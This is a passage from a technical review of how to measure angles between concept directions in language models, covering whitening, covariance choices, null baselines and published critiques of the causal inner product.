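- **Mistral-7B:** Without the special token, the massive activation sits on the first full stop, according to *House of Cards* (2024). With the token at the start, it moves there. With the token inserted after the full stop, both positions have one.
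- **LLaMA-2 and Mixtral:** Adding the special token left the positions unchanged in LLaMA-2 7B and 13B but shifted some in Mixtral-8x7B, as *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports.

Massive activations can also contaminate a covariance estimated from last tokens. If a prompt for Mistral-7B is one sentence without the special token, its last token is the first full stop, where the massive activation occurs. Discarding every token whose activation norm exceeds, say, ten times the median removes these outliers at any position.

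### Centring and pooling

An uncentred matrix adds μμᵀ to the covariance, as in the formula for added variance with e = μ and k = 1. The largest eigenvalue usually rises, and the angle between two concepts increases if their components along the mean have the same sign. The unembedding rows in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) have an average cosine of 0.518 with their mean. When the rows are scaled to unit length, at least 0.518², or 27%, of their total squared length lies along the mean direction, and centring would remove most of it.

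Pooling two sets of prompts has the same form. If their shares are q and 1 − q, the pooled covariance is the weighted average of their covariances plus q(1 − q)·DDᵀ, where D is the difference between their means. Mixing two templates, languages or chat formats therefore adds one large eigenvalue along D. If D is unrelated to the concepts, the extra term has little effect on their angles under exact whitening. If a concept's direction is close to D, its angles with other concepts move towards 90°. Subtracting each set's mean before pooling prevents this.

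Pooling activations across models makes sense only if the models' coordinates correspond, as they roughly do for a base model and its fine-tuned versions. Unrelated models may not have the same number of dimensions.

### Activations or unembedding rows

A covariance of unembedding rows can be computed without any texts, which removes many of these choices but introduces others. Feucht contrasts it with the covariances in ROME and LEACE, which describe activations over many inputs. Feucht also suggests that covariances could be computed from other weight matrices in the model in the same way.

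Angles between activation displacements should be weighted by the unembedding covariance, not its inverse. Adding a displacement λ to the last activation changes the score of a token with unembedding row γ by γᵀλ. For a randomly chosen token, the changes from λ₁ and λ₂ have covariance λ₁ᵀCov(γ)λ₂. Park and colleagues therefore multiply rows by Cov(γ)^(-1/2) and activation displacements by Cov(γ)^(1/2). The resulting cosine between two displacements is the correlation between their effects on the token scores. If two directions have unembedding variances of 4 and 0.01, the first gets 400 times the weight of the second. Using the inverse would reverse this ratio and give the most weight to directions that barely affect the output.

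Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, use this version, with the Euclidean metric as the alternative. They divide each prompt pair's activation difference by its length under the chosen metric, then add up the results. The reference matrix therefore changes the concept direction as well as any angle computed from it.

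The angle also depends on which tokens are used to fit the whitening. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) fits its whitening on the whole Gemma vocabulary and applies it to the words in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning. Fitting on the WordNet words alone would have given them equal variance in every direction and removed much of the structure under study. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) likewise uses one transform for several languages, so that angles between their concept directions are comparable. Because the vocabulary contains tokens from all those languages, differences between languages contribute to the covariance and can widen the angles between language directions.

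Another choice is how much weight to give each token. "The" makes up about 6% of English text and is over a million times as frequent as "isotropy", but each has a single row in a vocabulary matrix. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) compared equal weights with weights proportional to word frequency, using static word vectors, which assign one vector to each word regardless of context. The scores below are rank correlations between cosines and human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100.

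| Vectors and test | Equal weights | Frequency weights |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, sentence pairs (STS-B) | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| word2vec, sentence pairs (STS-B) | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| GloVe, word pairs (WordSim353) | 82.3 | 80.9 |
| GloVe, word pairs (MEN) | 84.4 | 84.0 |

Weighting by word frequency greatly improved scores on sentence tests but slightly lowered them on single-word tests. A sentence vector is a sum of word vectors, so it depends on their lengths. The word tests depend only on directions, which makes them closer to a comparison of concept angles. Yokoi and colleagues discount the word tests as unrepresentative of natural language, since WordSim353 has only about 200 ratings of common nouns. They also found that taking the frequencies from the test set improved the sentence scores, so the best reference data depended on the task. Activations sampled from running text already reflect word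 frequency and need no further weights.

The closest evidence for concept directions is a robustness check by Acharya and colleagues, who recomputed the Gini deviation for eight versions of the reference matrix. The Gini deviation is more negative the further a direction lies towards the low-variance end of the spectrum. The values are averages over 17 models.

| Reference matrix | Uncentred | Centred |
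|---|---|---|
| Unembedding rows, selected languages | −0.275 | −0.288 |
| The same, weighted by frequency | −0.350 | −0.367 |
| Unembedding rows, full vocabulary | −0.274 | −0.271 |
| Input embeddings | −0.271 | −0.269 |

The token set and centring hardly affected the average, but frequency weights changed it by about 0.08. This change might not be specific to concepts, because the comparison of the eight versions does not subtract a random baseline.

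These results provide little information about angles, because the Gini deviation uses only the squared components of a direction along each eigenvector. Flipping the sign of any component does not change the score. If two directions each have components of equal magnitude along the same two low-variance eigenvectors, their scores are identical whether they are 0°, 90° or 180° apart. The average could therefore stay stable while individual angles change a lot. All eight matrices also come from vocabulary weights, so the check does not cover a change of corpus, token position or layer.

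### Comparing layers and models

When each layer has its own covariance, an angle can change from layer to layer even if the concept directions don't. The displacements (10, 1) and (10, −1) are 90° apart under Σ = diag(100, 1), but 53° apart in a layer where the second variance is 4. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* uses a separate covariance for each layer, and its whitened cosine goes from −0.23 at layer 30 to −0.05 at layer 34. Recomputing the cosine of layer 34's directions with layer 30's covariance would show how much of this change comes from the directions.

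The covariance changes greatly with depth. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, the dominant first-token component lasts from roughly 20% to 85% of a model's depth, and norms become more equal after that. If the reference data include first tokens, an angle regularised by a fraction of the average eigenvalue would therefore be nearly Euclidean in the middle layers and closer to fully whitened at the end.

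Using one metric for all layers avoids this. Acharya and colleagues measured every layer's concept directions against the same unembedding matrix. The average Gini deviation was −0.009 at the embedding layer, −0.171 at the first transformer layer, −0.295 halfway through and −0.277 at the end. Since the matrix was fixed, the directions must have changed. A shared activation metric could be the average of all layers' covariances, each divided by its trace so that late layers with large norms do not dominate. With a shared metric, however, the cosine no longer equals the correlation between the best readout scores at any particular layer.

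A shared metric also allows comparisons between directions from different layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the Euclidean metric because all layers add to the same residual stream. In Gemma-3 12B, its steering vectors for three kinds of prompt cue had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, although they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. In a comparison across datasets, a vector from layer 3 aligned with none of the others. Either the dataset or the early layer could explain this.

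Whitening each vector with its own layer's covariance and then taking the cosine is not a good substitute, because the result then depends on the kind of whitening. The correlation between readout scores does extend to two layers. Let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be their covariances over the same texts, and Σ₁₂ the cross-covariance, which records how each coordinate of the first layer varies with each coordinate of the second. The correlation between the best readout scores for u at the first layer and v at the second is

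uᵀΣ₁⁻¹Σ₁₂Σ₂⁻¹v / (√(uᵀΣ₁⁻¹u) · √(vᵀΣ₂⁻¹v))

If the layers are the same, this measure is the ordinary whitened cosine. It requires no shared coordinates, so it also works for two models with different dimensions. Both models need to process the same texts, and the researcher needs to match their token positions, for example by using the last token of each text.

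## Tests against random concepts, scrambled covariances and outside measures

Even with suitable reference data and enough samples, a whitened angle of 85° means little by itself, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. A study therefore has to compare its angle with the angles between unrelated or meaningless concepts.

### Chance levels

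Let u and v be independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance C, and measure their angle with the inner product uᵀGv. The average of (uᵀGv)² is tr(GCGC), and the average of uᵀGu is tr(GC). When many directions contribute, the mean squared cosine is therefore about

tr(GCGC) / (tr GC)²

| Random vectors | Inner product | Mean squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal variance in every direction (C = I) | Euclidean | 1/d |
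| Spread like the reference data (C = Σ) | Euclidean | tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² |
| Spread like the reference data (C = Σ) | Mahalanobis | 1/d |
| Equal variance in every direction (C = I) | Mahalanobis | tr(Σ⁻²) / (tr Σ⁻¹)² |

In 4,096 dimensions, a mean squared cosine of 1/d corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.016, so about 95% of random angles lie between 88° and 92°. Differences between randomly chosen groups of reference activations give this baseline after whitening, because their covariance is proportional to Σ. Random vectors whose coordinates are all drawn from the same normal distribution can have much larger cosines after whitening, because the smallest eigenvalues of Σ dominate its inverse. If ten eigenvalues are 0.0001 and the other 4,086 are 1, the typical cosine is about 0.30, and an angle of 72° is unremarkable.

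For two random k-dimensional subspaces that are isotropic after whitening, each squared entry of Q_AᵀQ_B averages 1/d. The score, which is the mean squared cosine, is the sum of these k² squared entries divided by k, so it averages k/d. If the subspaces have different dimensions, the larger one replaces k in k/d. Two nine-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions have an expected score of 0.002, but their smallest principal angle is about 85° because it is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. Each principal angle therefore needs its own baseline, which a simulation with random matrices can supply.

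Here d is the number of dimensions the subspaces could have occupied, which may be far smaller than the model's width. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* compares the similarity matrices of 15-word trees, so its chance level is k/15. At k = 5, random subspaces would give an overlap of one third. The same chance level applies after truncation to 15 principal components.

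Exceeding a random baseline can still be weak evidence. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, the ridge gives equal, maximal weight to at least 1,449 dimensions of the 3B model. Random isotropic vectors in that model would typically have a whitened cosine of at most 0.026 in magnitude, while the reported average in late layers is about −0.20. But the study's safety and reasoning directions are both differences between activations of texts, and two such differences can share a component for text length or style. Directions computed the same way from unrelated contrasts would make a better baseline.

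### Matching the null to the claim

A null model removes the effect a study claims to have found and keeps everything else the same, so different claims need different null models.

| Claim | Null model | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions are closer than arbitrary directions | Random vectors | The inner product |
| The angle depends on the concepts, beyond the design of the experiment | Shuffled labels | The texts, group sizes and shared examples |
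| The geometry is specific to meaningful categories | Nonsense word groups | Category sizes, nesting and estimation method |
| The covariance's eigenvectors matter | Scrambled eigenvectors | The eigenvalues |

Shuffling the labels reproduces artefacts that random vectors do not, such as the error that two concepts share when they use the same neutral texts. It also reveals when there are too few samples. The angle then depends only on the labels, so applying one permutation to the examples of both concepts always returns exactly the original angle. For matched pairs, the equivalent test swaps the two members of each pair at random.

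Randomly re-pairing words doesn't work as a control for concept directions computed as a difference of means. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) randomly reassigned the second words within relations from the Big Analogy Test Set, a collection of word pairs. The differences between paired words can keep pointing in similar directions even after this reassignment. Their average stays the same because it equals the mean of the second words minus the mean of the first, regardless of the pairing. Re-pairing countries and capitals would therefore leave the difference-of-means direction, and every angle computed from it, unchanged.

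What a shuffle test can show also depends on how widely the labels are shuffled. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* uses one shuffle across the whole vocabulary and another within each tree. The second keeps all the pairwise similarities among the tree's words and changes only which word occupies which position. A result that beats the first shuffle but not the second would show that the tree contains related words, but not that the model arranges them in a hierarchy.

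A study that makes claims about context can scramble the contexts instead. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) randomly moved words between positions in six sentence templates, then measured how similarly different models arrange the same words. It used centred kernel alignment, which compares tables of similarities. The models were more similar with real contexts than with scrambled ones at every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers. This measure doesn't involve whitened angles, but the same control would work for them.

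Concepts that should be close are also a useful comparison. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) computed Euclidean principal angles between seven categories of unsafe content in the text encoder of an image generator, and compared them with the angles between unrelated harmless categories and between groups of dog breeds. The angles between unsafe categories were similar to those between unrelated ones. The angles between groups of dog breeds were smaller, so the result can't be explained by the measure giving large angles for every pair.

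### The causal inner product

The best-known claim about whitened concept angles comes from Park, Choe and Veitch's *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They call two concepts causally separable if either can vary freely without changing the other. For example, output language and gender are causally separable because a model can write "king", "queen", "roi" or "reine". A causal inner product is one under which every pair of causally separable concepts is perpendicular.

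Their framework concerns the last step of a language model, where an activation λ gives each token a score λᵀγ, with γ the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Cain's argument about coordinates applies to this step. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, any invertible change of the activations leaves the output probabilities unchanged if the rows change to match. Choosing an inner product therefore takes a further requirement, and Park and colleagues required separable concepts to be perpendicular. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch describes this as a property we want and build into the inner product, and says the Euclidean inner product generally lacks it.

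A concept W has two directions in this framework. The unembedding direction γ̄_W comes from differences between rows, such as "queen" minus "king". The activation direction λ̄_W is a shift that makes the model favour W and leaves separable concepts alone. This means

λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0

for every concept Z separable from W. Now suppose that γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_Z is a causal inner product. Then Mγ̄_W meets both conditions. If the concepts separable from W, together with W, span the whole space, no other direction does, apart from changes of length. The matrix M thus converts readout directions into displacements.

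Nobody can list enough separable concepts to find M directly, so Park and colleagues estimate it from the vocabulary. They assume that for a randomly chosen token, the scores λ̄_Wᵀγ and λ̄_Zᵀγ of two separable concepts are unrelated, so their covariance λ̄_WᵀCov(γ)λ̄_Z is zero. With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, this covariance equals γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z, and the assumption makes the two concepts perpendicular. The corresponding whitening map for a token y is

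g(y) = Cov(γ)^(-1/2) · (γ(y) − E[γ])

The assumption about the vocabulary is the weakest one. Language and capitalisation are separable because a writer can vary them independently, but they are correlated among tokens because German capitalises its nouns. *When Language Representations Interact* found that contrasts involving German overlap with capitalisation under this inner product.

In LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found that most unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular and that related concepts overlapped more. A poster by Park, Choe and Veitch also compares differences between matched words with differences between random word pairs, and finds that the matched differences align more closely with their concept's direction. This comparison is good evidence that the directions exist, but it does not test whether separable concepts are perpendicular.

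In 2024, Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch extended the framework to hierarchies. They gave each category a vector ℓ and predicted that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal":

ℓ_animal ⊥ (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal)

They also predicted that sibling categories form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent shape in other dimensions. Plots of WordNet categories in Gemma-2B agreed with both predictions.

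### Nonsense categories with the same geometry

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, used the published code and settings to rerun this analysis on three kinds of input for which the geometry should not hold.

- **Emotions:** Six categories, including joy and sadness. Words for joy lay around zero on the sadness axis, although the critics expected negative values for an opposite.
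- **Nonsense:** Five groups of roughly a hundred unrelated words each. One began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The groups showed the same perpendicularity and formed a simplex.
- **Random weights:** An untrained, random unembedding matrix also gave perpendicular category vectors and polytopes for the animal categories.

The critics explain these results in two steps. First, if the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening makes all token vectors perpendicular. They illustrate this with a vocabulary of the letters a to f, calling three letters "bleggs" and the rest "rubes", then dividing the bleggs further. Every predicted relation holds for these invented categories. Second, because real models have many more tokens than dimensions, the critics turn to random vectors in a high number of dimensions, d, where the cosine between two vectors is typically about 1/√d in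 size.

A direct calculation shows why the hierarchical relation appears. Suppose that token vectors are perpendicular to each other and have squared length L. Divide Km tokens into K categories of m tokens each, and represent each category, as well as the parent that contains them all, by its average. The parent P then has squared length L/(Km), and its inner product with any category C is also L/(Km). Hence

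Pᵀ(C − P) = 0

whatever the words mean. The category averages are perpendicular and equally long, so they form a regular simplex. With five categories, parent and category are 63° apart. The published vectors come from linear discriminant analysis instead of plain averages, so the calculation applies to them only roughly.

Whitening also fixes the average similarity of tokens, even if their vectors aren't random. Over all pairs of tokens in the vocabulary, including each token paired with itself, the mean of (g_iᵀg_j)² is exactly d. The mean squared length is also d. If the lengths are similar, a typical cosine must therefore be close to 1/√d, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Training can change which pairs of tokens are similar but has little effect on this average.

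A reader commenting on the critique identifies another problem, in the original plot of animals and mammals. The code includes the mammals among the animals when it computes the animal direction, so they lie in the upper right of the plot by construction. The vertical axis is the mammal vector minus its component along the animal vector, so the two axes are perpendicular whatever the data.

The critique also has weaknesses. Its exact proof requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, but Gemma-2B has about 125 tokens per dimension. It compares real and nonsense categories by the appearance of plots and does not report the distribution of cosines for either, so a small but consistent difference could have gone unnoticed.

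The emotion test is also less damaging than it looks. By the critics' account, Park and colleagues replied by email that some contexts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. Under their definition the two are separable, so they need not be negatively correlated. A decomposition supports this. If joy is e + s and sadness is e − s, where e is what emotion words share and s, perpendicular to e, is what distinguishes the two, then their inner product is ‖e‖² − ‖s‖², which is zero when e and s have the same length. A researcher can still steer a model both ways by adding or subtracting 2s, the direction from sadness to joy, although the critics worry that perpendicular opposites would make this impossible.

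Park and colleagues also sent the critics new results with better shuffling controls for the WordNet hierarchy. These results address the objection about nonsense categories, which is the stronger part of the critique. A near-right angle between two category vectors is still poor evidence for separability, since arbitrary word groups produce it too. A pair is informative when its angle differs from 90° by more than the angles between shuffled categories do.

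### What scrambled eigenvectors test

Acharya and colleagues asked whether the causal inner product helps to transfer concept directions between languages. Their baseline, Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation that best maps one set of vectors onto another. The whitened version transforms a direction v by

Σ_target^(1/2) Qᵀ Σ_source^(-1/2) v

where Q is the rotation and each Σ is an uncentred covariance of the unembedding rows for one language's tokens. For the control, they kept the eigenvalues of each Σ and replaced its eigenvectors with random perpendicular ones, using five random seeds.

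The test covered 17 models and four language pairs, for a total of 68 combinations. Whitening with the true eigenvectors beat plain Procrustes alignment in 50.3% of comparisons, and whitening with random eigenvectors beat it in 51.0%. The average gains were 0.0009 and 0.0010, and a paired test found no difference between the two versions (p = 0.95). Without the English–French pair, the win rates were 49.2% and 50.9%.

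Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit of whitening to the damping of high-variance directions, regardless of their meaning. That explanation doesn't fit the control, because a matrix with random eigenvectors damps random directions rather than high-variance ones. Both kinds of whitening also won only about half the time, which shows that neither helped with this task.

The ridge of 0.1 that Acharya and colleagues add to every eigenvalue may have contributed. Before the ridge is added, the eigenvalues sum to the average squared length of the rows. If that sum were 1, the average eigenvalue in 4,096 dimensions would be 0.00024, about 400 times smaller than the ridge. The metric would then be almost Euclidean, and true and random eigenvectors would give similar results whatever they encode. The paper reports condition numbers from 2,600 to 284,000. If these describe the matrices after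 the ridge is added, the largest eigenvalue must be at least 260 in every model. The eigenvalues would therefore be needed to tell whether the ridge dominated the metric.

Even a clear null result on transfer would not show that the choice of metric is unimportant for angles. Transfer maps a vector from one language to another with a fitted rotation, which can compensate for a poor metric. Measuring the angle between two vectors in one space involves no fitting, so it lacks that correction.

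Applying the same scrambling to an angle gives a more direct test. Let u and v have unit length and Euclidean cosine c, and average over random eigenvectors. The inner product uᵀΣ⁻¹v then averages c·tr(Σ⁻¹)/d, and both squared lengths average tr(Σ⁻¹)/d. A covariance with scrambled eigenvectors therefore gives a cosine centred near the Euclidean cosine. For perpendicular vectors, the standard deviation is about

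√( tr(Σ⁻²)/(tr Σ⁻¹)² − 1/d )

If half of 4,096 eigenvalues are 1.9 and half are 0.1, the random scatter in the whitened cosine is 0.014. The eigenvalues alone produce only this scatter, so a systematic difference between the whitened and Euclidean angles must come from how the eigenvectors lie relative to the concepts. Comparing a whitened cosine with a few hundred computed from scrambled eigenvectors takes little computation and would show whether the true eigenvectors matter for that pair of concepts.

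### Human ratings and word-association tests

The strongest evidence for whitening comes from comparisons with human judgements. Ono and colleagues whitened word vectors before applying the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures social biases. The test scores a target word, such as "rose", by its average cosine with pleasant words minus its average cosine with unpleasant ones. This score is closely related to a concept angle because it equals the dot product of the word's unit vector with a pleasant–unpleasant direction. The effect size is the difference between the mean scores of two groups of target words, such as flowers and insects, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all target words.

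The study used seven models and ten standard tests. For each model, it estimated a mean and covariance from up to 100,000 vectors and added a ridge of 0.001. It compared cosines with human similarity ratings for words (WordSim-353 and SimLex-999) and sentences (STS-B). The table gives rank correlations before and after whitening, and the number of bias tests that crossed the 5% significance threshold in either direction.

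| Model | Mean cosine before whitening | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | STS-B | Bias tests changed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.26 → 0.62 | 0.10 → 0.41 | 0.43 → 0.60 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.27 → 0.46 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 1 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0.41 → 0.47 | 0.63 → 0.58 | 5 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.85 → 0.81 | 3 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.84 → 0.79 | 4 |
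| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 1 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.71 → 0.68 | 3 |

Whitening greatly improved GPT-2's agreement with human ratings. It also improved agreement for BERT and RoBERTa on words, but reduced it for BERT on sentences. For the two SimCSE models, whose contrastive training already spreads their vectors more evenly, whitening did not reliably improve agreement on words and reduced it on sentences.

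The change of inner product may not account for all of these gains, because the procedure also subtracts the mean and the study did not test centring alone. Concept directions contain no shared mean to subtract, so some of GPT-2's improvement may not appear when researchers compare these directions.

In the bias tests, 22 of 70 results (31%) changed significance, with twelve losing it and ten gaining it. Eight of the twelve losses were in the three tests of racial bias, but these tests use overlapping word lists, so the losses aren't eight independent findings. For instance, GloVe's effect size after whitening is 0.81 in two of the three tests.

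Whitening changed some effects substantially. In GPT-2, the association of mental and physical illness with temporary and permanent conditions went from −0.01 to 1.55, and the effect for musical instruments and weapons went from −0.87 to 1.05. Ono and colleagues count the instruments and weapons result as newly significant, but their test is one-sided. Its p-value before whitening was 0.9993, so a test for the opposite effect would have been highly significant. Whitening therefore reversed a strong effect, and the new direction agrees with the human preference for instruments over weapons.

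The number of threshold crossings is a poor measure of how many angles changed materially. In SimCSE-BERT, the p-value for the illness test fell from 0.052 to 0.002, while one racial-bias result rose from 0.02 to 0.10. GloVe and word2vec have one fixed vector per word, but for the other five models Ono and colleagues averaged each word's vector over up to 20 sampled sentences. A different sample might also have moved some of those models' results across the threshold. Repeating the raw analysis with new sentences would show how often resampling alone does this. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the ridge or the reference corpus, and they recommend reporting results with and without whitening.

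### Contrasts between languages

*When Language Representations Interact* applies the causal inner product to concepts with known relationships. The study covers four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 language pairs, the researchers averaged the differences between the unembedding rows of words and their translations, using only single-token words. They also included three non-linguistic concepts, such as male–female.

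As a check that the directions exist, each word pair was projected onto a direction estimated without that pair. Translation pairs usually had clearly positive projections, while the projections of random word pairs centred on zero. The signal was strong for English–French and weaker for Dutch–Swedish.

Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. The researchers acknowledge that whitening in high dimensions can by itself produce this result, so they focus on the exceptions, which follow linguistic relationships. This is more informative than counting perpendicular pairs, but two parts of the pattern follow from arithmetic.

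Of the 378 pairs of language contrasts, 168 have a language in common. If the vectors for English, French and German are perpendicular and equally long, English–French and English–German are 60° apart, as with concepts that share a neutral set. For contrasts with four different languages, such as French–Spanish and German–Dutch, the inner product of the two differences is

fᵀg − fᵀd − sᵀg + sᵀd

with the sign convention French minus Spanish and German minus Dutch. It is zero whenever all four similarities between the families are equal, however large they are. A right angle here says that French is no closer to German than Spanish is, relative to Dutch. It does not say that the model represents the languages independently.

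A relabelling test would show whether the exceptions follow language families more closely than expected by chance. It involves recomputing the agreement for every way of dividing the eight languages into two groups of four. There are only 35 such divisions, so the smallest possible p-value for a single model is about 0.03. Adding a third family would make the test much more sensitive.

The study also reports that each family forms a simplex perpendicular to the family's direction. Any four points form a simplex (a tetrahedron) unless they lie in one plane, and the calculation with nested averages makes it perpendicular even for arbitrary groups. The distances inside the tetrahedron are more informative, because closely related languages lie nearer to each other.

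Two further experiments compare the directions with measures other than the angle. In one, the researchers scored French and Spanish Wikipedia passages along each concept direction. Directions that involve French or Spanish separated the passages clearly, while male–female and German–English hardly did. Italian–Portuguese also separated them to some extent, so a concept can affect measurements of another that is nominally separable from it.

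The study then added concept directions to the activations. In all three models, the relative probability of the paired words generally shifted as expected, and more strongly with larger steps. Control over generated text remained limited. The heatmaps of concept angles use only the causal inner product, so the study cannot show that this metric describes the languages better than the Euclidean one.

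### Predicting interference between interventions

A whitened angle would be most useful if it predicted the side effects of steering. When a researcher steers a model by adding a multiple α of the first concept's displacement δ₁ to an activation, the best linear readout for a second concept changes by αδ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₂. If each effect is measured in standard deviations of its own score, the side effect on the second readout divided by the intended effect on the first equals the whitened cosine.

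This follows from algebra, but we can't use it alone to predict the model's behaviour, which depends on what later layers read from the activation. In the earlier example, with δ₁ = (10, 1), δ₂ = (10, −1) and Σ = diag(100, 1), adding δ₁ leaves the best readout for the second concept unchanged but raises the ordinary dot product with δ₂ by 99, about one standard deviation of that score. If later layers use something close to the dot product, the Euclidean angle is the better guide.

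None of the studies discussed here tests whether whitened angles predict interference between steering interventions better than Euclidean ones. The bilingual study measures each intervention's effect on its own concept. The steering experiment by Acharya and colleagues examines how much a direction disturbs prediction in general, not whether steering one concept changes another. Sharma and colleagues did measure effects across refusal categories, but only with Euclidean subspaces.

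Geometry alone may not be enough. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Interventions showed that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers transferred the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. The model also arranges months in a circle, so its geometry alone would suggest that it computes the answer by rotation.

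A direct test of interference would steer each concept in turn, with step sizes chosen to give the same intended effect, and measure the change in every other concept's behaviour. One could then compare how well Euclidean, whitened and scrambled-eigenvector cosines predict those changes for concepts not used to choose the ridge or the layer. Steering formality, for example, may change the language more than steering the language changes formality. A cosine is the same in both directions, so no choice of inner product could predict that difference. The 27 concepts that Acharya and colleagues used would give 702 ordered pairs. Each concept appears in 52 of them, so the standard errors should come from resampling concepts instead of pairs.
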